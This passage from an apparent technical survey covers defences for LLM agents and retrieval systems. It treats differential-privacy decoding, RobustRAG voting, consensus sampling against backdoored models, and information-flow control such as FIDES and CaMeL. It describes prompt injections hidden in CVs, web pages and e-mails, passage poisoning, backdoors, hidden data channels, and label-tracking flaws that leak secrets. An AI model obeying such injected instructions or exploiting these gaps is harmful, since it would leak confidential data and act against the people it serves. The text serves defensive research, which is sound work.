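Replacing one document with a blank changes the average by at most C/B. An earlier method clipped the whole logits, which mostly encode grammar and general knowledge that needs no protection. In one example from medical notes, the differences had about a tenth of the spread of the whole logits. The program can therefore clip them with a much smaller C without distorting the text, and needs fewer documents to hide each one's contribution.

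For T tokens, the Rényi divergence at every order α is at most ρα, where

ρ = TC²/(2B²τ²)

Unlike the limit in DP-Fusion, this one holds at all orders, so the employer can convert it to ε at whichever order gives the smallest ε. Suppose the target is an ε of 10 with a δ of one in a million, which allows a ρ of about 1.35. For a text of 500 tokens based on seven documents, with τ = 1, C can be at most 0.51. In the earlier example, where "yes" had a 10% chance, one document could then raise it to at most 11.4%, while all seven together could raise it to 24%.

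This suits facts that many documents share, because their contributions reinforce one another while each remains small. It helps much less with a single CV, because C would have to be 0.07 to meet the same target, and the agent would then hardly take the CV into account.

Vinod and colleagues also avoid sampling from the whole vocabulary, where many unlikely tokens together can spoil a text. They keep the 100 tokens with the highest public logits, plus any whose logits are at most 2C/B below the cut-off. The choice must not depend on the private documents, because otherwise adding one document could move a token from zero probability to a positive one, which no finite ε allows.

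They tested the method on hospital discharge notes with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, generating 1,000 synthetic notes at each setting. The MAUVE score below measures how closely the synthetic notes resemble the real ones, with a maximum of 100%.

| Method | ε | Private documents per note | Model runs per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private documents | 0 | 0 | 1 | 68.6% |
| InvisibleInk | 1 | 7 | 8 | 66.9% |
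| InvisibleInk | 10 | 7 | 8 | 72.0% |
| InvisibleInk | 10 | 31 | 32 | 75.0% |
| Earlier method, clipping whole logits | 10 | 127 | about 128 | 70.1% |

The saving in computing power is large, but the gain over using no private documents is only 3.4 points with seven documents and 6.4 with 31. At an ε of 1, seven documents gave no gain. The guarantee also applies to each document rather than to each patient.

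### Private examples in a prompt

Models can learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. The employer might show the hiring agent several past applications with the recruiters' decisions. Those examples are private, and without a limit on their influence, the agent could repeat a former applicant's details to a new applicant.

One form of private in-context learning replaces the real examples with synthetic ones. The employer could divide 28 past applications into four batches of seven and use clipped logits to write one synthetic application from each batch. Because each real application contributes to only one synthetic text, the ε for each text is also the ε for the whole set. The agent can then use the four texts in any number of prompts without weakening the guarantee, since nothing computed from the texts can reveal more about the originals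 than the texts themselves do.

This takes less computation than blending at every later step. It also works with a commercial model that doesn't expose its logits, as long as the employer generates the synthetic texts with a model that does. According to Vinod and colleagues, many earlier methods could produce only enough text for a handful of such examples. They were also often limited to short or tightly constrained outputs.

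The guarantee covers the past applicants but not the person whose CV the agent is now reading. It is also a poor defence against a poisoned example, because at an ε of 10, one planted application could multiply the chance of a harmful synthetic text by up to about 22,000. A person can at least read the four short texts before the agent uses them, whereas a model's parameters can't be checked by reading them.

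### Noise on long inputs

Blending takes a lot of compute when the protected text is very long, because every extra run has to process it. Clipping has the same problem. *DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead adds noise to the text before the model processes it. This is meant to let someone use an outside company's model on a private document of up to 1.8 million tokens without revealing the document to that company.

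A program on the user's computer converts each token to its vector, adds random noise and replaces the token with the one whose vector is nearest to the result. It sends the altered text to the outside model in chunks of about 5,000 tokens. After each chunk, the model updates a short summary of the information relevant to the question, and it answers from the summary and the last chunk. The program keeps a list of its replacements so it can restore the original words in the answer.

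Since the outside company receives only altered text, the guarantee for that text also covers everything the company's model computes from it. Generating each output token uses none of the budget, so the method can handle such long documents.

Liu and colleagues tested values of ε from 6 to 8, but as in STAMP, these apply per token and per unit of distance, and add up over the text. With an ε of 7, replacing each token in a 20-token passage with one at a distance of 1 gives an exponent of 140. The method makes single words uncertain but gives no useful bound for a sentence or a document.

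The main test used 128 questions at each length that each required combining facts from a long collection of documents. The table shows how often the seven-billion-parameter model's answer contained the correct phrase when ε was 7.

| Method | 7,000 tokens | 448,000 tokens | 1.8 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole altered text given to a long-context model | 46% | 9% | Too long |
| Existing summarising method | 73% | 67% | 56% |
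| DP-MIND | 76% | 72% | 59% |

Most of the improvement came from reading the text in chunks with a trained summariser, which other researchers had developed for ordinary text. Training on altered text and restoring the original words added three to five points at these lengths. More noise lowered the scores considerably. At ε = 6, DP-MIND scored 56% on the shortest documents and 39% on the longest.

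The method also protects against a different observer, the company that runs the model. The noise hides the document from that company, but the final answer contains the original words again, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. If the hiring agent used this method to write an e-mail, the company would see an altered salary ceiling, but the program on the employer's computer could restore the real figure just before sending the e-mail to the applicant.

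## Separate runs combined by vote or agreement

Blending can limit a passage's influence only if the program can identify that passage. Suppose the hiring agent searches the web to check whether a certificate on a CV requires a supervised exam. The search returns ten pages, and the applicant may have written any one of them. The program can answer the question ten times, reading one page each time, and then combine the answers. The applicant's page can then affect only one of the ten answers, however persuasive it is.

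### A vote over passages

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the model's context. The paper's system, RobustRAG, is designed to resist an attacker who knows everything about the defence and can write any text and place it anywhere in the search ranking. The only restriction is that the attacker controls at most k′ of the retrieved passages.

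When a question has a fixed set of answers, RobustRAG counts votes, much as Levine and Feizi do with models trained on separate shards. Suppose seven of the ten pages lead the model to answer YES and three lead it to answer NO. If the applicant rewrites one of the seven, YES still wins 6 to 4. Rewriting two can make the vote 5 to 5, in which case the answer depends on the tie-breaking rule.

An applicant is more likely to publish new pages than to rewrite other people's. Each new page pushes the lowest-ranked page out of the top ten, so the damage depends on which votes disappear. If two new pages displace two YES votes, the remaining honest votes are 5 to 3, and the new pages' two false NO votes produce a 5 to 5 tie. If they displace two NO votes, the final count is still 7 to 3. RobustRAG certifies an answer when its lead among the remaining honest votes is greater than k′.

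Because this limit applies to each passage rather than each author, an applicant who gets five pages into the top ten has five votes. The employer might therefore treat all pages from one website as a single group. Splitting a CV into passages doesn't protect the employer either, because the applicant wrote them all.

### Combining free text

A simple vote fails on free text because it would count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. RobustRAG's keyword method avoids this problem and works with any model that returns text:

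1. Ask the question once for each passage, telling the model to reply "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
2. Extract the keywords from each remaining answer, counting a keyword at most once per answer.
3. Keep the keywords whose counts reach a threshold. For short answers, the threshold is 20% of the number of remaining answers, up to a maximum of three.
4. Ask the question again, giving the model only these keywords in alphabetical order and none of the passages.

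If all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two of the answers to reach the final prompt, so a false word that appears only in the corrupted answer is left out. The attacker can still add a second vote to a word that one uncorrupted answer contains. To certify a result, the program tries every combination of these borderline words in the final prompt and records the worst answer. If there are more than 15 such words, it certifies nothing.

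The threshold must be greater than the number of corrupted passages. If only five passages produce an answer, the threshold falls to one, and a single corrupted passage can insert any word. The certification procedure in the paper doesn't check for this case, so the certified results for the keyword method may be too high unless the researchers' code checks for it.

A second method combines the runs at every token. It adds up the next-token probabilities from all the passages. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a margin η, the method picks the token with the highest total. Otherwise, it picks the token that the model would choose without any passages.

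Since every probability lies between 0 and 1, one added passage can change the lead by at most 1. With η = 4, a lead above 5 among the honest passages guarantees the leading token, and a lead of 3 or less guarantees the no-passage token. If the lead is between 3 and 5, the attacker can decide which of these two tokens appears but can't introduce a third token. The certification procedure has to follow both possibilities, so the number of texts to check can double at each such token.

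### Certified and ordinary accuracy

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each question set and on 50 biographies, using ten passages from Google Search for each. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B with at most one corrupted passage. RobustRAG used voting for the multiple-choice questions and keywords for the other tasks. The figures are percentages, except for the biography scores, which another model assigned out of 100.

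| Task | No passages | All passages together | Separate passages | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, current events | 21 | 79 | 78 | 69 |
| Short answers, current events | 2 | 61 | 64 | 34 |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 10 | 57 | 56 | 31 |
| Biographies | 19.6 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

A certified accuracy of 69% means the answers to 69% of the questions stay correct no matter what the attacker writes in one passage. Reading the passages separately hardly affected ordinary accuracy on questions, but it lowered the biography score by almost ten points.

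The certified figures should be compared with the results of a model that reads no passages, since passages can't corrupt its answers. Llama-2 did badly without passages, so its certified results are a real gain. Mistral-7B answered 30% of the Natural Questions correctly without passages, while its best certified accuracy with them was 29%. On biographies, it scored 59.4 without passages, and its best certified score with them was 51.2. The passages improved Mistral's ordinary results on both tasks, but its guaranteed performance was better without them.

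In tests with known attacks, RobustRAG did much better than its certificates guarantee. When one passage contained a prompt injection, Llama-2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the short-answer questions on current events if it read all the passages together, but only 12% with the keyword method. A stronger attack might succeed more often, but it couldn't push accuracy below a valid certified figure.

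The certification procedure needs honest passages and the correct answer, so it can evaluate a system on a benchmark but can't check a live answer. With a simple vote, the employer can still tell from the count whether a corrupt page could have changed the result. If the count is 7 to 3 and at most one page is corrupt, the honest votes favour the same answer by at least 6 to 3.

Reading several passages in each run gives the model more information but leaves fewer votes. For Mistral, groups of three raised the token method's accuracy on current events from 62% to 69%, matching ordinary RAG. But ten passages make only four groups, so one corrupted passage can spoil a quarter of the answers, and certified accuracy fell. With one passage per run, RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. The slowdown was less than tenfold because each run had much less text to read.

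### Selecting a typical set of passages

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, try to avoid generating so many answers by selecting passages first. Their program retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible sets of three. It represents each set by an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its content, and measures the angles between the embeddings. For each set, it finds the smallest angle that covers more than half of all the sets. It picks the set for which this angle is smallest, as the most central one. The model receives a weighted average of the embeddings of the three passages in that set.

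If one of the eight passages is poisoned, 35 of the 56 sets are clean. If two are poisoned, only 20 are clean, and the method no longer has the clean majority it needs. A unanimous vote over eight separate passages could withstand three corrupted ones. Tan and colleagues also tested 20 passages with four of them poisoned. At most 49% of the sets of three are clean in that case, so their guarantee doesn't cover those results.

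The theorem bounds the angle by which poisoning can move the selected centre, but not the resulting change in the model's answer. The angles are also large. On Natural Questions, under the PoisonedRAG attack, the average bound was about 70 degrees for Mistral-7B and 100 degrees for Vicuna-7B. Unrelated embeddings are typically about 90 degrees apart, so the Vicuna bound would allow poisoning to replace the selected content with something unrelated.

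The proof that the selected set is clean also requires poisoned sets to be far from most clean ones. The paper states in its description of the attacker that it does not assume this, but its appendix states that the condition is necessary. An attacker who knows how the search system computes embeddings could try to write a false passage that closely resembles the honest ones.

The next table shows results with one poisoned passage out of eight. Each cell gives the share of correct answers, followed by the share of attacks that succeeded. HotpotQA is a set of questions designed to require facts from more than one document.

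| Model and questions | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG | PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 26%, 46% | 66%, 9% | 62%, 1% |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 17%, 48% | 56%, 24% | 37%, 3% |
| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | 31%, 45% | 40%, 8% | 49%, 1% |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | 23%, 43% | 31%, 10% | 49%, 0% |

PRA-RAG let fewer attacks through, but it was more accurate than RobustRAG only with Vicuna. It took about 6 seconds per question on Natural Questions, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. The attacks planted false information. Tan and colleagues don't focus on prompt injection, so the results are only weak evidence of how these defenses would handle a page that gives the hiring agent instructions.

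### Questions that need several passages

Suppose one page gives the dates when an applicant worked at a company, and another gives the date when the company adopted a programming language. Both pages are needed to tell whether the applicant could have used the language there. A run given only one page should answer "I don't know", and voting over such answers cannot recover the connection. Larger groups help only if both pages are in the same group. PRA-RAG can put both pages in one set, but a page with a unique fact may look like an outlier.

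Xiang and colleagues suggest, as future work, splitting such a question into parts that can each be answered from a single passage. Each part would need enough uncorrupted pages for the correct answer to win its vote, and a wrong answer to the first part could misdirect the search for the second.

HotpotQA should be a good test of how large this problem is, but the results without an attack are mixed. RobustRAG scored 57% with Mistral, compared with 55% for ordinary RAG, but only 44% with Vicuna, where ordinary RAG also scored 55%. Its loss with Vicuna was even larger on Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough. For PRA-RAG with Mistral, the paper reports 49% in one table and 38% in another. The models may have answered many HotpotQA questions from a single passage or from their training, so these scores don't isolate the effect of separating the passages.

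### Consensus sampling

Separate runs of one model share any fault that the model has. A backdoor in the hiring agent's model, for example, could affect all ten votes. Consensus sampling, the method of Kalai and colleagues, therefore combines k different models. The employer assumes that at least s of them are safe but doesn't need to know which ones. For a given prompt, the program does the following:

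1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it write a complete output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k values.
4. If the output is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain, which means returning no answer.

Suppose there are three models and three possible outputs: two acceptable e-mails, a and b, and an unsafe one, u. Let s = 2 and R = 5.

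| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all three | Average of the lowest two | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.25 | 68% |
| b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.20 | 67% |
| u | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0% |

Each round produces an accepted output with probability 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45. All five rounds fail with probability 0.55⁵, or about 5%. The program returns output *a* 53% of the time and *b* 42% of the time, and it never returns *u*. A plain mixture, which returns the first output drawn, would return *u* a third of the time.

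### Why the risk is limited

The proof starts with one round. The program draws an output y with a probability equal to the average over all k models. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance cancels that average and leaves the average of the s lowest probabilities. Now let U be any set of unsafe outputs, let pᵢ(U) be the probability that model i produces one of them, and let S be the s models for which this probability is lowest. Then

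P(output in U) ≤ R × Σ_{y in U} [average of the s lowest pᵢ(y)]

≤ R × Σ_{y in U} (1/s) Σ_{i in S} pᵢ(y)

= R × (1/s) Σ_{i in S} pᵢ(U)

The first line adds up the chances over R rounds. The second holds because, for each y, the average of the s lowest probabilities is no higher than the average for any other s models. The last line is R times the mean risk of the safest s models. The proof works for every set U, so nobody has to list the unsafe outputs or recognise one.

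The true factor is often lower than R. If Z is the probability that a round produces an accepted output, the factor is [1 − (1 − Z)^R]/Z. This is 2.1 in the example, and no number of rounds would raise it above 2.2. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no method that always answers can have a worst-case factor below 1/Z.

Each response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or 2.6 bits when R = 5. Kalai and colleagues consider R hypothetical candidate outputs drawn from the safe models alone, and show that the unsafe models can affect the result only by determining which candidate the program returns, or whether it returns none. That leaves R + 1 possibilities. They also use maximal leakage to prove the same bound for prompts that vary.

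This bound covers only what the unsafe models reveal beyond what the safe ones already do. If all three models read the salary ceiling, a safe model may disclose it, and consensus sampling won't prevent that. The employer could instead withhold the ceiling from s of the models. The probability of any e-mail would then be at most R times its average probability under those s models. Withholding a CV from s models would limit its influence in the same way.

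### Low overlap between models

Consensus sampling returns an answer only when enough models give it a reasonable probability. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. The first two models in the example have an overlap of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. When more than half of the models are safe, Z is at least the safe models' overlap divided by s, which is 0.45 here.

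Overlap can shrink quickly in longer texts. If the first two models each make 1,000 independent choices between a and b with the same probabilities as before, their complete sequences overlap by only about 0.14%. If the third model still agrees with neither, keeping abstention near 5% takes roughly 4,000 rounds. The risk bound then rises to 4,000 times the safe models' risk, and the leakage bound to 12 bits.

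The problem needn't be this severe in real texts, since a model continuing a text tends to follow the conventions it has already used. Overlap is also easier to achieve for short or tightly specified answers. If the hiring agent's models each give ADVANCE a probability near 90%, they overlap almost completely. For longer texts, Kalai and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, having several large models write short hints for one small, trusted model, which then writes the output.

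The image experiment avoided the problem. Two of its three sources were the same ordinary image model, and the third used that model to hide a 20-digit card number in each picture. Across 30 prompts, consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%. The third source was also easy to reject, because it assigned its own picture a probability of one and every other picture a probability of zero.

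### Shared faults and repeated calls

The guarantee depends on how safe the safest s models are. If a prompt injection works on every model 90% of the time, a bound of R times 90% provides no limit. Some prompts that bypass safety training work on many models, and Kalai and colleagues expect their method to be more useful against backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in more than k − s models. But models from different companies may train on many of the same web pages, so the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' study might reach several models at once.

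Repeated calls weaken both bounds. If the employer reruns the program whenever it abstains, three attempts with R = 5 amount to 15 rounds. Even without retries, 20 e-mails could together carry up to 52 bits of hidden information, far more than it takes to encode a salary.

As with blending, many commercial models are unsuitable, because the program needs the probability each model assigns to a complete text, including texts the other models wrote.

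### Near access-freeness

Consensus sampling developed from a method for copyright protection that Vyas, Kakade and Barak published in 2023. Their condition, near access-freeness, requires that no output be much more likely than it would be from a model that never had access to a given copyrighted work. As Kalai and colleagues describe it, the method trains models on separate parts of the data and samples only where the models agree.

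With two models, one version takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each output and divides it by the overlap, which is the sum of these smaller values, so that the results add up to 1. If a work appears in only one model's training data, any output is then at most 1/overlap times as likely as it is under the model trained without that work. This limit is about 1.1 times for an overlap of 0.9, but 100 times for an overlap of 0.01.

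This corresponds to consensus sampling with s = 1 and no limit on the number of rounds. Vyas and colleagues didn't design the method for hostile models, and a single hostile model could reduce the overlap to almost nothing. In their experiments, they found little overlap even between harmless language models trained in the same way. Kalai and colleagues cite a later method, CP-Fuse (2025), as a more practical way to combine models for copyright protection.

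### Models trained on different access levels

A similar combination can keep one department's documents from reaching another department through a shared model. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) divides a company's access levels into two groups and trains one model on each group's documents. It combines the two models' distributions at every token so that a token needs support from both. To serve users in one department, it also trains the other model on that department's documents, so that both models can use them.

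Suppose four salary figures are possible. A model trained without the salary records gives each figure 25%, while a model trained with them gives the right figure 97% and each wrong one 1%. Taking the smaller probability for each figure leaves 25% for the right one and 1% for each wrong one, so the right one gets 89% after rescaling. DOMBA first divides each probability by the geometric mean of that model's probabilities for all tokens. It then takes the smaller of the two relative values and rescales, which gives the right figure 51%. Consensus sampling with s = 1 and R = 1 would return the right figure only 25% of the time, but it would abstain 72% of the time. DOMBA always answers, so it has to distribute that 72% among the four figures.

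Segal and colleagues prove a bound on how far a token's relative value can rise above its value in either model. The bound is the square root of the models' typical disagreement, where typical disagreement is the geometric mean, over all tokens, of the factor by which the two models' relative values differ. In the example, the disagreement is 5.6 and the bound is 2.4. No other way of combining the models has a lower worst case. But the bound changes with the context and covers one token at a time, so the employer can't set it in advance as it can with ε or R.

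The researchers tested DOMBA with a 117-million-parameter model from 2018 on reviews of 50 films. They treated each film as an access level and its cast members' names as secrets. The table shows perplexity on reviews the user could access, and how often an attack ranked a real cast member's name above a decoy for a film the user could not access. Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

| Training | Perplexity (lower is better) | Attack success |
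|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 41.6 | 83% |
| DOMBA | 42.5 | 62% |
| A separate model for each film | 54.2 | Not tested, as it never saw the other films |

DOMBA was almost as useful as the unprotected model, though the attack still did better than chance. DOMBA requires running two models instead of one.

As with linked passages in blending, this protection works only if each secret stays within one group. If a secret appears in both groups, both models learn it, and requiring them to agree no longer hides it. When shared secrets connect all the departments, directly or through a chain, the departments can't be split in a way that keeps each secret in one group.

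## Labels and fixed-format answers in AI agents

The model in an agent only proposes tool calls. An ordinary program carries them out, and it can enforce a limit even when an injected instruction controls everything the model writes. Information-flow control (IFC) enforces such limits by attaching labels such as "untrusted" or "confidential" to data and blocking actions that depend on data with the wrong labels. Unlike blending and consensus sampling, IFC doesn't need the model's probabilities, so it works with commercial models that return only text and tool calls.

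### Labels and the check before a tool call

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives each piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (public or confidential). Trusted public data carries the fewest restrictions, and untrusted confidential data carries the most. The labels form a lattice, an order in which any two labels have a join, which is the least restrictive label at least as strict as both.

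Anything computed from several inputs takes the join of their labels. If the hiring agent combines the salary ceiling (trusted, confidential) with a CV (untrusted, public), the result is untrusted and confidential.

A confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers. The join of two such labels keeps only the people on both lists. If the recruiter, the manager and the applicant may read the CV, but only the recruiter and the manager may read the ceiling, only those two may read a text based on both.

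Nobody can tell exactly which parts of the context a model used, so FIDES gives each response the join of all the labels in that context. The tool that fetches the data attaches the labels, because an injected sentence could change them if the model assigned them.

Before each tool call, the program checks the labels against a policy, which typically contains two rules:

- **Integrity:** a consequential call, such as a payment, may go ahead only if it is based on trusted data.
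- **Confidentiality:** data may go out only if every recipient is one of its permitted readers.

The confidentiality rule limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it. An applicant's text could still cause the agent to send an e-mail, but that e-mail cannot contain the ceiling unless every recipient is allowed to see the ceiling.

### An e-mail task in FIDES

In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, an agent has to read the top three e-mails in a mailbox, check whether any requests a meeting and, if so, create the calendar event. An ordinary agent loads the e-mails into its context, which makes everything it does next untrusted. The integrity rule then blocks the calendar call, even if the request is genuine.

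FIDES avoids this by keeping the text of the e-mails away from the main model:

1. The main model calls the tool that reads e-mail. The program stores the untrusted text in memory and shows the model only the name of a variable, such as #read_emails_0.
2. The main model asks a second model whether the variable contains a meeting request. This quarantined model can read the e-mails but has no tools, and the program allows it to output only "true" or "false".
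3. The program stores the answer in a new variable, and the main model asks to see it. The main model's context now contains one untrusted value, which the policy can accept because it is only a yes or a no.
4. If the answer is yes, the main model asks the quarantined model to put the details of the event into a fixed set of fields. These go into another variable, which the main model doesn't open.
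5. The main model calls the calendar tool and gives the variable's name as the argument. The program checks the policy, inserts the details and makes the call.

The main model never reads a sentence from an e-mail, so an injected instruction to forward the mailbox cannot reach it. The instruction does reach the quarantined model, but that model can at worst return a wrong yes or no, or wrong details for the event.

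This arrangement builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The pattern separates the model that reads untrusted text from the one that can use tools. FIDES uses labels to hide only the data that would make the context more restricted, so the main model can still read trusted results.

The last step needs a looser integrity rule that requires the choice of tool to be trusted but allows untrusted event details. If the employer also requires trusted details, the agent cannot complete the task.

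### A plan written in advance

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. Its main model writes a short program from the user's request. For the hiring agent, the program might fetch a CV, have a quarantined model extract the years of Python experience, compare that number with five and record a recommendation. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the label of every value and checks the policy before each tool call. A sentence in the CV can change the extracted number but cannot add a step to the program.

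The plan can undo this protection. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on a task that required reading a file and following its instructions. The main model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's text determined which tool ran. With the policy checks switched off, an injected instruction succeeded.

Garby and colleagues also found errors in how CaMeL tracks labels. Suppose a program starts with two public flags, A and B, both set to true. If the salary ceiling is above $100,000, the program sets A to false. Then, if A is still true, it sets B to false. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program assigns a value to it. With a high ceiling, A becomes false and confidential, and B stays true because the program skips the line that would have changed it. With a low ceiling, A stays true and public, and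 B becomes false. In both cases B is still public, and its value reveals whether the ceiling is above $100,000.

CaMeL can also leak information when it retries failed programs, because the loop that restarts them is ordinary Python code that doesn't track labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry can reveal another bit of it.

### How much a fixed-format answer can carry

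The capacity theorem described earlier implies that a fixed-format answer with n possible values can reveal at most log₂ n bits, however the quarantined model chooses it.

| Format | Possible answers | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of 20 contacts | 20 | 4.3 |
| Yes or no, plus one of 20 contacts | 40 | 5.3 |
| A day of the year | 365 | 8.5 |
| 100 tokens of free text from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000¹⁰⁰ | 1,661 |

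The count has to include every outcome the main model can observe. If the main model can see that the quarantined model failed to answer, a yes-or-no question has three outcomes and carries up to 1.6 bits. As with repeated e-mails, the bits from repeated questions add up, so the employer also needs to limit the total bits for the whole task.

FIDES includes a value's format in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted e-mail but reject free text from the same source. Garby and colleagues' system has a command, *endorse*, that marks an untrusted value as trusted. In one of their examples, a quarantined model sorts an e-mail into one of a few categories, and the program endorses the category and uses it as the subject line of a reply. The sender can influence the subject line only by affecting which category the model chooses.

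The number of bits in an answer doesn't measure how much harm it can do. Suppose an agent asks a quarantined model whether an invoice matches an order, and pays $50,000 if the answer is yes. The answer carries only one bit, but a sentence hidden in the invoice may be able to turn every no into a yes. The choice of which of 20 colleagues receives a routine reminder carries 4.3 bits and can do very little damage.

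Capacity limits how many answers an attacker can choose between, but the harm depends on the worst of them. The employer should therefore work out what would happen if an attacker picked each permitted answer. For the invoice, a yes shouldn't be enough to release the money. Ordinary code could also require the amount and account number to match a trusted record of the order.

### What the guarantee covers

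IFC limits which actions may depend on which data, but it doesn't check whether the data is correct. In the calendar example, an injected sentence could still change the date or add a participant. Costa and colleagues describe an e-mail that tells the quarantined model to write an empty summary. FIDES would send that summary to the user's chosen recipient, because the policy allows the message to contain untrusted text.

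Its formal guarantee for confidential data, explicit secrecy, is also weaker than noninterference. For any fixed sequence of steps, changing the confidential data must not change what the agent writes to public places. The guarantee does not cover what someone can learn from the choice of steps. If the agent invites an applicant to a second interview only when the ceiling is above $100,000, an applicant who knows this rule can infer that from the invitation, even though it contains no confidential text. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because, like Štorek and colleagues, they consider noninterference too strict for a useful agent.

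*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES's tracking on 40 cases in which data affected an action only indirectly, through the program's control flow. The tracking missed 23 of them.

Garby and colleagues close this gap with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value carries a label, and so does the conversation with the model. When a program branches on a confidential value, everything it does inside that branch becomes confidential. They prove a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that the model writes while the agent is running.

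The theorem concerns an observer who may see only data up to a certain label, and two starting states that differ only in data the observer may not see. If the program always finishes, the observer sees the same distribution of results in both cases. If it sometimes doesn't finish, the total variation between the two distributions is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. A run that a policy check stops counts as unfinished. If every run finishes when the ceiling is low but 20% are stopped when it is high, the total variation is at most 0.1. This bound covers only completed runs, so an observer who can also see that a run stopped may learn more.

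This is consistent with the earlier result that transformers cannot satisfy noninterference. The model's response can depend on every word of the untrusted text, but the response and any code in it then carry the untrusted label. The theorem limits only what can affect values without that label, so it holds even if an attacker controls the model completely.

Its protection for a real agent rests on several assumptions:

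- The developer has labelled every source of data correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool.
- The program doesn't endorse untrusted data. If it does, that data can affect trusted actions, although a second theorem shows that endorsing it cannot make confidential data public.
- All tools and data sources are part of the program. Garby and colleagues list this as a limitation, because real agents use outside services.

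The proofs, checked with the proof assistant Lean, cover both the design of the language and the interpreter that runs the agent. This removes much of the usual risk that a program doesn't match its description, but it doesn't catch sources that the developer labelled wrongly.

### Task success and attack success

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with four simulated environments: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. The agent carries out tasks for a user while some of the data it reads contains injected instructions. The benchmark measures how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's.

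In tests of GPT-4o, an older model, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent without label checks and none when the checks were on. Without attacks, the ordinary agent's average task completion across the four environments was 84% without the checks and 42% with them. FIDES, with its hidden variables, completed 50% with the same checks. These tests left out the yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers described above. The researchers marked a field as untrusted only if the benchmark planted an attack in it. An employer doesn't know where attacks will appear and would have to mark more fields, which would probably block more tasks.

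Garby and colleagues tested newer models on the 16 banking tasks, running each task three times. Randori is their own agent, written in LLMbda. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| System | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | Not tested | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | Not tested | 37.5% |
| Randori | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
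| Randori without endorsement | Not tested | 62.5% | 54.2% |

CaMeL's checks cut its success rate by almost half. The margins of error are about ±19 to 27 percentage points, so the differences between Randori and CaMeL without its checks mean little. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, which may explain part of its advantage over CaMeL with the checks on.

CaMeL's checks prevented few attacks in this test because few succeeded without them. Across the two models, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the checks off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. Fixing the plan in advance had already stopped most attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file access that the plan for the user's task would never include. An attacker who knew the likely plan could concentrate on the other 47 combinations.

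Randori failed in 2 of 1,296 attack runs. In both, the user had asked it to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Labels cannot distinguish the real request from the false one because both come from the same untrusted file, so without endorsement the program blocks both.

Other tests in 2026 found similar losses:

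- In *SPA* (2026), label checks reduced successful attacks from 4 in 949 runs to none, but task success fell from 53.0% to 29.0%.
- *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) started with a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. The agent completed 83.7% of tasks with that defence alone and 33.2% when FIDES's label policy was added. A policy based on where data came from allowed 62.5%.
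- *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) checks the code that an agent writes against similar policies. Garby and colleagues cite its results on 21 Slack tasks, where the number completed fell from 15 to 8 once the policies were on. CaMeL completed 7.

Simpler checks can ignore the data and look only at the agent's actions. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that records the types of action an agent has taken and forbids certain combinations, such as reading a confidential document and then sending a message outside the company. Another check compares each action with the task the user declared. An undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 84% of AgentDojo tasks under attack. The checks lowered this by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked calls.

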